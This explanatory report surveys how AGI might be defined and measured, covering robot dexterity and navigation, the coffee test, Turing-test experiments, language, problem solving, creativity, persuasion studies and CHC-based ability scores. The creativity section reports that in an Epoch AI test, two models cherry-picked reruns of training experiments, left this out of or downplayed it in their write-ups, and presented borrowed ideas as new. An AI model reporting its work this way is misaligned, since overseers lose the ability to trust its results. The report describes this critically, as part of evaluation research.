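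A lack of transfer matters less in a warehouse, where the owner can arrange everything around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm now does the kind of picking that still needed a person when Brooks wrote in 2018. It handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, in a zone without people, and alerts a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

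Homes are much harder for robots, and people secretly or openly do much of the work that household robots appear to do. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tested Neo, a humanoid from the company 1X, it did none of its tasks autonomously, according to Fortune (2025). For complicated chores, an employee in a virtual-reality headset takes control. The San Francisco startup Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots that also rely on human control. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, admitted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that people mostly direct it.

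A reporter from MIT Technology Review later booked a Tau cleaning. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the robot stalled repeatedly on the first visit and left early. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. A co-founder said that the robot could by then vacuum and mop without human help. The service is close to the remotely steered helper that McKinsey had predicted.

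Remote operation makes demonstrations misleading, but it also provides a useful human baseline. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and grippers but the robot's own software cannot, the software is at fault, because both use the same body. If the person fails just as often, the body may be the problem. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence tested its newest model on an industrial robot for which it had no laundry-folding data. The robot folded T-shirts with 80 per cent success, which The Decoder reports matched experienced human operators using that robot for the first time.

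### Navigation

Navigation means knowing where one is, knowing what the surroundings are like and finding a way through them. A satellite signal gives a rough position outdoors but works badly inside buildings. A robot in a new building therefore has to draw a map and find its own place on it at the same time, although each job seems to require the other. The standard solution is called simultaneous localisation and mapping, and it works in a loop:

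1. The robot estimates how far it has moved, for example by counting the turns of its wheels. Wheels slip, so the error grows with every metre.
2. It scans its surroundings with a camera or laser and picks out features that are easy to recognise, such as corners and door frames.
3. It compares these features with its map. If a door frame appears half a metre to the left of where the map puts it, the robot's estimate of its own position, the map or both must be wrong, and it adjusts them to fit. It then adds any new features.
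4. When it comes back to a place it has already mapped, it can work out how much error has built up along the way and correct the whole route.

In 2020, Berruti and colleagues identified the weakness as planning through imagined spaces, as someone does when working out whether a sofa will fit round the bend in the stairs.

Since then, navigation has become the most commercially successful of the three skills. Rivière and Denain found robots delivering food in several cities, moving goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure with high reliability, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. One reason is that handling an object requires precise contact with it, while a delivery robot mostly has to avoid collisions.

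Driving provides the best human baseline for navigation, because millions of people drive and the authorities record their crashes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes crash comparisons from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, among the established benchmarks for non-text abilities. Waymo's researchers compared its crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers in the same areas, and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

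The company did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive, but within those limits the cars appear to be much safer than people. They must constantly predict what other road users will do next, which is a form of the imagined action that McKinsey found missing, but they are still narrow AI because they can only drive.

In an unfamiliar home, robots find stairs, clutter and knowing what each place is for harder than mapping. Tau's robot could not walk upstairs by itself, Koch told CBS News. Physical Intelligence has had more success with an earlier model, π0.5, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not always on the first try. Its developers aimed for this flexibility rather than great dexterity, so a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen may still handle objects clumsily.

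### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that needs all three skills at once. A machine has to enter an ordinary home it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. Almost any adult can do this, even with an unfamiliar type of coffee machine. Researchers have published results on tasks close to each step.

| Step | Main skill | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the kitchen and move around it | Navigation | Chores in unfamiliar homes, not always at the first try (Physical Intelligence) |
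| Spot the coffee, a mug and the machine | Perception | 90% of groups of easy vision questions entirely right (Kelly and colleagues) |
| Take a mug out of a cupboard | Fine motor skills | 81% on average over four tasks, two of them with cabinets (*FingerViP*) |
| Open the jar of coffee | Fine motor skills | At best 60% for a bottle cap (*RT²C*) |
| Work an unfamiliar machine | All three, and problem solving | 95% with an air fryer, after people improved the instructions (BusinessGhana) |

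The results come from different systems, and one robot would not necessarily match all of them. Errors also accumulate. If making coffee takes eight steps, and a robot has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will complete all eight without a mistake only 43 per cent of the time. A robot that notices a failure and tries again will do better, unless the failure can't be undone, such as dropping and breaking a jar.

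Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes the company's newest model as showing the first signs of recombining learned skills to solve new problems, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. In an early experiment, it succeeded with an air fryer 5 per cent of the time. A researcher told BusinessGhana that this rose to 95 per cent after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. The robot evidently already had the physical skill, but a robot that needs such carefully worded instructions would probably not pass Wozniak's coffee-making test.

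Robots have also prepared food in more favourable conditions. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a Chinese household robot, the SeeLight S1, fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It worked in a model apartment, not in a stranger's home as the test requires. In February, Rivière and Denain had found that no robot had yet attempted a complete recipe such as pasta or salad.

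Wozniak's coffee test for AGI is hard to pass by memorising answers, since every kitchen is different. But it does not specify how many kitchens the robot must succeed in, how long it may take or whether someone may advise it, and it would need to explicitly ban remote control by a person. A company could also train a robot only to make coffee, in which case passing would show little about its other abilities. Failing would be more informative, at least to anyone who thinks AGI must be able to do ordinary physical tasks.

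### Does AGI need a body?

Many researchers do not think AGI needs physical skills. Tests modelled on human cognitive exams leave out motor skills, while Gartner's definition requires AGI to learn in physical environments. The three main arguments in this dispute concern how intelligence develops, what it consists of and what people want AGI for.

Berruti and colleagues describe the argument from development as embodied cognition, the hypothesis that robots will have to learn through many senses, as small children do, and experience the world through a humanlike body if they are to develop mentally as humans do. A child learns what "heavy" and "behind" mean by lifting things and looking for them, and later uses the same ideas to think about a heavy workload or a hidden motive. A system that has only read the words might use them fluently without understanding them.

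The results on vision give this argument some support, because models are weakest at judging positions and counting objects, which children practise with their hands. But Kelly and colleagues note that the same models have helped to make progress on famous problems in mathematics, and they did so without ever having handled anything. So if a lack of physical experience limits a mind, it does not limit all of its abilities.

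Berruti and colleagues mention, in another context, that a fawn can stand within ten minutes of its birth and walk within hours. The fawn has not had time to learn much through its body, so it must have been born with much of the knowledge it needs. Evolution supplied that knowledge, which leaves open whether a machine could also acquire knowledge without a body. Robot developers are already trying this. Several of the leading systems that Rivière and Denain reviewed began as models trained on pictures and text, and learned to move afterwards. These systems' physical skill builds on knowledge acquired without a body, the reverse of the order that the hypothesis proposes.

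People who doubt that intelligence requires a body often point out that someone who is completely paralysed is still intelligent. A paralysed person cannot take keys out of a pocket but can tell a carer which pocket to try, so the ability to move cannot be part of intelligence. A defender of embodied cognition can reply that most paralysed people once moved and that their minds developed then. This reply is weaker for people who have never been able to use their limbs and are plainly intelligent, although they too have senses and a body that other people have held and carried.

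The argument therefore works against making dexterity a requirement for intelligence, but it works less well against requiring perception. Blind people and deaf people are intelligent, but a mind that had never received any information from outside could not have learned anything. A language model receives information as text, and the two sides disagree about whether text is enough.

The practical argument for including physical skills is that much of the work people do is physical, so a machine without hands cannot take their place, however clever it is. Gubrud's original definition was practical in this sense, and its examples included mines and aircraft. Anyone who defines AGI by paid work has to decide whether to count physical jobs. If physical jobs count, AGI is probably some way off. Barclays, a bank, estimates that companies deployed only 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 90 per cent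 of them in industrial settings. Ken Goldberg, who studies robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that it would take another decade of science before robots could clean homes effectively.

The practical argument and the argument from paralysis are compatible. A system could be as intelligent as a person and still be unable to do a plumber's job, just as a paralysed engineer might understand the plumbing perfectly but be unable to repair it. A poor score on bottle caps is irrelevant if the definition is about minds, but it matters a great deal if the definition is about replacing workers, because cleaners, cooks and carers spend much of their day opening things, carrying them and putting them back.

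## Language, problem solving, creativity and social understanding

McKinsey's other four capabilities are natural language understanding, problem solving, creativity, and social and emotional engagement. A system can show most of them through text alone, and AI has improved at them much faster than at handling objects. In 2020, Berruti and colleagues reported that AI lacked even a toddler's grasp of context and called empathy a distant prospect. The judgement about context is now badly out of date, but their doubts are more justified for work in which nobody has spelled out the problem.

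### Language

Understanding language means working out what a writer intends, including what the writer leaves unsaid. In the sentence "The movers could not get the piano through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano. Replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" the door, although the grammar is the same. To work out what "it" refers to, a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than the gap it goes through, a fact people rarely write down.

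If the next sentence is "So they took it off its hinges," "it" refers to the door, whatever the first sentence was about. The reader also has to infer that they removed the door to make the gap slightly wider.

A translator into French has to work out whether "it" refers to a piano or a door, because "piano" is masculine in French ("il") and "door" is feminine ("elle"). In 2020, Berruti and colleagues cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who thought that translation programs had become fairly accurate without understanding context over several sentences. They also warned that a program could pass a school science exam and still be narrow AI.

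The best models now rarely fail questions that people find easy, unless they involve pictures, so a question about a single sentence is no longer much of a test. A long conversation with a suspicious stranger is harder, because one remark that ignores what came before can reveal that the speaker is a machine.

### The Turing test

In the standard version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then picks the one that seems human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Judges guessing at random would pick the machine half the time.

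The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent experiments, with nearly 500 participants. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they gave some models only a basic instruction and others the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

| System | Length of chat | Persona | How often judges picked it as the human |
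|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | Yes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | No | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | No | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 15 minutes | No | 17% |

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to make the test harder by running it in Finnish. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The 36 judges could ask anything and take as long as they liked, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. After each question, a judge saw both answers side by side and guessed which was human. Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. In the final decisions, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

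There were too few games for the final decisions alone to rule out that Finnish judges would be right about two times in three. The guesses about individual answers are stronger evidence that the judges did no better than chance, since 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were too unsure to count.

Some judges looked for answers that did not fit the earlier conversation, but this did not help them. This method would have easily caught a model that lost track after a sentence or two. Hofstadter's criticism was reasonable when he made it, but it does not apply to current models.

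Colloquial language was the judges' most misleading clue. They cited spoken-style Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times and were right only twice. Although they knew their own language well, their idea of what AI could do with it was outdated.

It is less clear what else passing the test shows. GPT-4.5's success rate halved without the persona, though its command of English was presumably the same. Judges tended to take typing errors and ignorance of a topic as signs of a human, so a machine does better if it hides some of its abilities. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Segersven and Henttonen similarly treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and point out that the result also depends on the judges.

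*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three positions on whether language models have passed the Turing test. Some people think that they have and therefore show signs of thinking, some agree that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that any model has passed. The controlled experiments make the last position hard to defend for ordinary typed conversation. The first two groups disagree about whether good conversation is evidence of anything more than conversational skill.

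### Is language enough for AGI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues for the claim in its title and compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it was the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do many different things.

By their account, a narrow system performs tasks that its engineers chose in advance, while a language model can attempt a new task described to it. They made up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A model cannot have practised finding equiantonyms, but it can try to find them once it is given the definition. They regarded this ability, called in-context learning, as especially important for general AI.

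Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. The argument is that models learn by predicting words, and to predict the last word of "The piano would not go through the door because the door was too", a model needs something that functions like knowledge of pianos and doors. Making billions of such predictions requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. Since people can describe nearly any task in words, they can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things.

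*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language makes general reasoning feasible for a computer by compressing the world into a manageable number of abstract terms. According to the paper, AI systems without extensive language training have not shown the same general reasoning.

*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) places the claim in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show what is wrong with any particular model. The claim has since gained support, including from four academics who restated it in a *Nature* commentary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary as concluding that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems now exist.

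A more specific objection draws on studies of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that people with severe aphasia can still do algebra and reason about what others are thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* examined two people with extensive damage to the brain's language areas. Neither could name any pictured object aloud, but the study concluded that people can understand events shown without words even when those areas do not work. If language and reasoning are separate in people, a machine might have language without reasoning.

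However, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) reported in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks. This may be because larger injuries damage both abilities, in which case neither need depend on the other. A few people reason well without language, and their cases are better evidence on whether one ability can exist without the other. But these people had language before they were injured, so their cases do not show that someone could have learned to reason without it.

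Another problem with the objection is that it does not contradict Agüera y Arcas's claim that a machine with language will also be able to reason. Aphasia shows that people can reason without language, but a counterexample to his claim would be a machine that talks fluently and reasons badly. He told Musser that language models, unlike brains, have no clean separation between the two abilities.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that fluency alone is not enough for general intelligence. They mention older chatbots that occasionally fooled people by changing the subject and repeating stored text. They also limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, express in language and score. Many jobs include work that can't be scored, because nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. Even a model that met their description perfectly might therefore be a poor substitute for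 an employee.

### Problem solving

The hardest exam questions no longer separate AI from human experts as clearly as they once did. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. In the January 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

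AI has also solved problems that had no known answer. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had resisted proof since the nineteenth century and was proved with AI in November 2026. On December 2, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that an Anthropic model found an operator that does not, and that computer proof checkers verified a formal version of the argument.

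McKinsey gives an everyday example of problem solving, in which a home robot finds a room dark and has to work out why. The cause might be the bulb, the switch, a fuse or a power cut. A sensible person would try another light first, because that takes a second and rules out several causes at once, then replace the bulb and check that the new one works.

An exam question comes with a stated problem and the relevant facts, and someone can check the answer. In the dark room, the robot first has to notice that something is wrong and then decide which facts to collect, and its first theory may be mistaken. In 2020, Berruti and colleagues thought that no known system had the common sense to do this or a general ability to simulate what might happen.

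Abductive reasoning means working backwards from a symptom to its most likely cause. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) measures the effort of models that write out their reasoning by the length of that text, and finds that it matches human effort. This suggests that similar problems are hard for both, though a model can spend as much effort as a person and still reach the wrong answer.

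Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment closer to the case of the broken light. Researchers secretly made a scientific simulator unreliable in various ways, then gave it to models. According to Clark, only a couple of the most powerful models could measure where the simulator was accurate and adjust their estimates. Older models could not do this at all. Some AI can now diagnose an unexpected fault, at least in a simulated laboratory, so the 2020 judgement is too pessimistic about the best systems.

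AI models are still unreliable at everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. One of these, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. A high score on expert questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can do an expert's job.

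### Creativity

McKinsey's entry on creativity is mainly about code, which AI now routinely works with. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies code entirely through AI systems. He also reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. That is about the highest score the test can usefully measure.

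AI can also improve on good human work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that rewrote a small but heavily used piece of the code behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, and beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The engineers who set the task judged that its strategy resembled that of the best human entries "but executed better". But people devised Muon, a new training method that cut training time by 21 per cent and was one of the deeper advances in a public contest to train a language model quickly.

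McKinsey also asked for "novel methods" of improving code, and Epoch AI tested something close to that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported on whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, without internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, run experiments and beat an already strong method.

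Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models' write-ups were misleading. When their methods failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. Because results vary randomly between runs, this makes a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. A laboratory that used these models would have to check every result, which would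 cancel much of the benefit.

GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but its version still did worse than the original. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, and many human projects produce nothing. A better baseline would be a group of researchers with the same computing time and no knowledge of SDPO. The test also covers only one invention so far. The inflated results are a problem whatever the baseline, because an honest researcher who found nothing would say so.

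AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The agents could do the engineering but lacked the creativity and judgement that open-ended research needs.

AI may not stay at this level for long. In *LLMs training other LLMs*, Clark (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent on a benchmark in which agents try to improve another model, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 per cent about six months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

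The results in mathematics make it hard to say that AI cannot be original. In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and that he could have done everything it did, only more slowly. Two months later, AI was helping to settle questions that had defeated generations of mathematicians. One likely reason AI has shown more originality in mathematics than in AI research is that a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Testing a new training method takes long experiments with noisy results, and someone has to judge when to abandon it.

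Art is harder still to score. Berruti and colleagues thought in 2020 that human-level creativity needed further advances, but they set no standard for it. Asking people to guess whether a person or a machine made a picture would not measure creativity, since a competent imitation of a familiar style could fool them. The 2020 claim is therefore too vague to disprove in the case of art. It is out of date for writing and improving code, though AI still falls short of people at inventing the methods that the code implements.

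### Social understanding

McKinsey's last capability combines several skills that a system can have separately, such as recognising an emotion (noticing that a customer is angry), inferring a belief (realising that the customer is angry because they think the company charged them twice) and influencing people (getting the customer to stay). A good salesperson might influence people without much of the other two skills, by repeating an excellent offer.

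**Recognising emotions.** In 2020, Berruti and colleagues noted that call centres already used software to detect anger or worry in a caller's voice. Another of their requirements is that people should want to deal with the machine, and there is now good evidence on this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. On average, participants found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

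But those ratings measure the impression the AI made. A program that answered everyone warmly might get the same ratings without detecting how anyone felt. The conversations were also in text, with no face or voice to read. A proper test would need a correct answer for each face, which is hard to find because people often misjudge emotions themselves. If the answer comes from a majority vote, a machine that matches it may only be repeating the voters' mistakes.

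Models are also unconvincing when they talk about some feelings. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the facts and slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear. McKinsey's doubts about machine empathy therefore remain unrefuted, though machines can evidently seem empathetic.

**Inferring beliefs.** In the Finnish Turing test, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write instructions that would make it a believable human, rather than writing a persona themselves. To do that well, it had to anticipate what strangers believe about machines. The instructions were to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendliness, to forget details now and then, and to write like someone typing quickly on a phone.

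This worked, although Bergen had doubted that models could do it. He told Dolan that they could appear human but were perhaps less able to "figure out what it would take". ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, though its training data may have included accounts of earlier Turing tests. The researchers also helped it by telling it how long each human answer was.

The model predicted a common opinion about AI, whereas Brooks's false-belief task, with the toy elephant, requires tracking what one particular person has and has not seen. A colleague has to do this all the time, for example by remembering who missed yesterday's meeting. The Finnish result is encouraging but does not show that a model can do this reliably.

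**Influencing people.** The evidence is strongest for persuasion, where AI is ahead of people. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and chose the topics.

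| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement, even though it let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI was also better at raising money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

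The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages, it matched the coached debaters but did not beat them. Speed therefore does not account for all of its skill, but its lead apparently did not come from understanding people better. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

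Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after four and a half months. Everyone in the study was talking to a stranger, so Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the AI against anyone who, like a friend or a family doctor, could draw on years of knowing the person.

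## Definitions based on tests of human mental abilities

McKinsey's list of skills came from a roboticist's examples of what AI could not yet do. Two groups of researchers instead used more than a century of psychological tests of human mental abilities to decide what an AGI should be able to do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the abilities into a single score out of 100. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer a profile of ten separate results.

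A definition is harder to rig if its list of required abilities comes from an existing psychological theory. Anyone who writes a new list can leave out whatever a favoured system does badly. Aguilera Briones points out that with an existing list, nobody can drop an inconvenient ability without openly revising the definition.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones. It relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together.

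Suppose a thousand people take tests in vocabulary, general knowledge, shape puzzles and number series. People who know many words usually know many facts, and people who are good at shape puzzles tend to be good at number series. A statistician can explain most of this pattern with two underlying abilities, one for acquired knowledge and one for working out new problems. But people who do well on any one test also tend to be above average on the rest, so the two abilities are related. This suggests a further factor behind them all, which psychologists call general intelligence, or *g*.

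CHC theory comes from applying this reasoning to a century of test results, and it sorts abilities into three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has *g* at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Reasoning about new problems, for example, is a broad ability that includes the narrow ability to infer a rule from examples. McGrew's broad abilities also include smell, touch and the control of movement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory in some form.

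Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "general intelligence". Psychologists use the term, or *g*, to describe how people differ, so a person with a low *g* can still hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a job. AI researchers want to know whether a machine can do what nearly everyone can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has mostly ignored the psychological research, which already had a definition of general intelligence. That definition sets no threshold that a machine could cross, so it would not have settled the debate.

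### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper's 33 authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus. By "well-educated" they mean someone who has mastered everything on their list, which a university degree does not guarantee. They do not require the AI to have the combined knowledge of every expert.

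Their method has four steps:

1. They took ten broad abilities from CHC theory and gave each 10 points, so that a system needs breadth to score well.
2. They divided each ability into narrower ones and shared out its points. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus.
3. They described tasks for each narrow ability, many of them adapted from tests that psychologists give to people.
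4. A tester tries the tasks on a system, awards the points and adds them up. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8 | 9 | Culture |
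| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 | Inferring rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 | Mostly sounds and images |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | Everywhere |
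| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 | Invented facts, some fluency tests |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of the rest |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten tests |
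| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Each ability has a maximum of 10 points, and GPT-5 reached it in mathematics, so the models that have since helped to prove famous theorems would score no higher on that ability.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for 2026 models. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and *A minimal dynamical model*, which appeared in November, used the group's published figures. AGI Society noted in September that nobody had directly tested GPT-6 Astra on some abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

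Newer models have probably closed some of GPT-5's gaps. GPT-5 lost two points for inferring rules from examples, a skill also required by ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that GPT-5's best version scored about 18 per cent on that benchmark. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 95 per cent. Vision has improved too, though the best models still miscount objects and misjudge positions in simple pictures.

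The list excludes touch and motor skills, although McGrew's 16 abilities include them. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They did not apply this rule consistently, because the list includes auditory processing, which also depends on sensors, and one of their speed tests involves moving a virtual mouse. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing and a few elsewhere, despite being obviously intelligent. Even if a score of 100 would be good evidence of general intelligence, a lower score therefore does not prove that a mind lacks it.

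Aguilera Briones also found that the definition does not specify whether answering when prompted is enough. If a system answered every question correctly but never started a task on its own, two testers could reasonably disagree about whether it was AGI.

### How to combine ten scores

Adding up points lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Fourati objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential, such as memory. Other kinds of average penalise weaknesses more heavily.

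Take a system that scores 90 per cent on one ability and 10 per cent on another. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 50. Its geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. Its harmonic mean, which gives still more weight to the lower score, is 18. All three belong to one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

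GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57, but their geometric mean is 0, because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is 0. The geometric mean would still be 0 if GPT-5 had scored 100 on the other nine.

Fourati did not want to choose one value of p. The "coherence-based" measure is the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1:

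Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati used a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point higher than in the current table, and replaced zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula works for negative values of p.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 | Ten points gained on one ability make up for ten lost on another |
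| Intermediate mean (p = 0.5) | 16 | 50 | A strength makes up for only part of a weakness |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 | The lowest scores largely decide the result |
| Coherence score (average over p) | 7 | 24 | Every value of p from −1 to 1 deserves equal weight |

GPT-5's geometric mean in the table is 16 rather than 0 only because a tiny number replaced its zero for memory storage. If the replacement were 1 per cent, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the coherence score about 36. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a system that remembers 1 per cent from one that remembers a ten-thousandth of that, so GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is much less exact than it looks.

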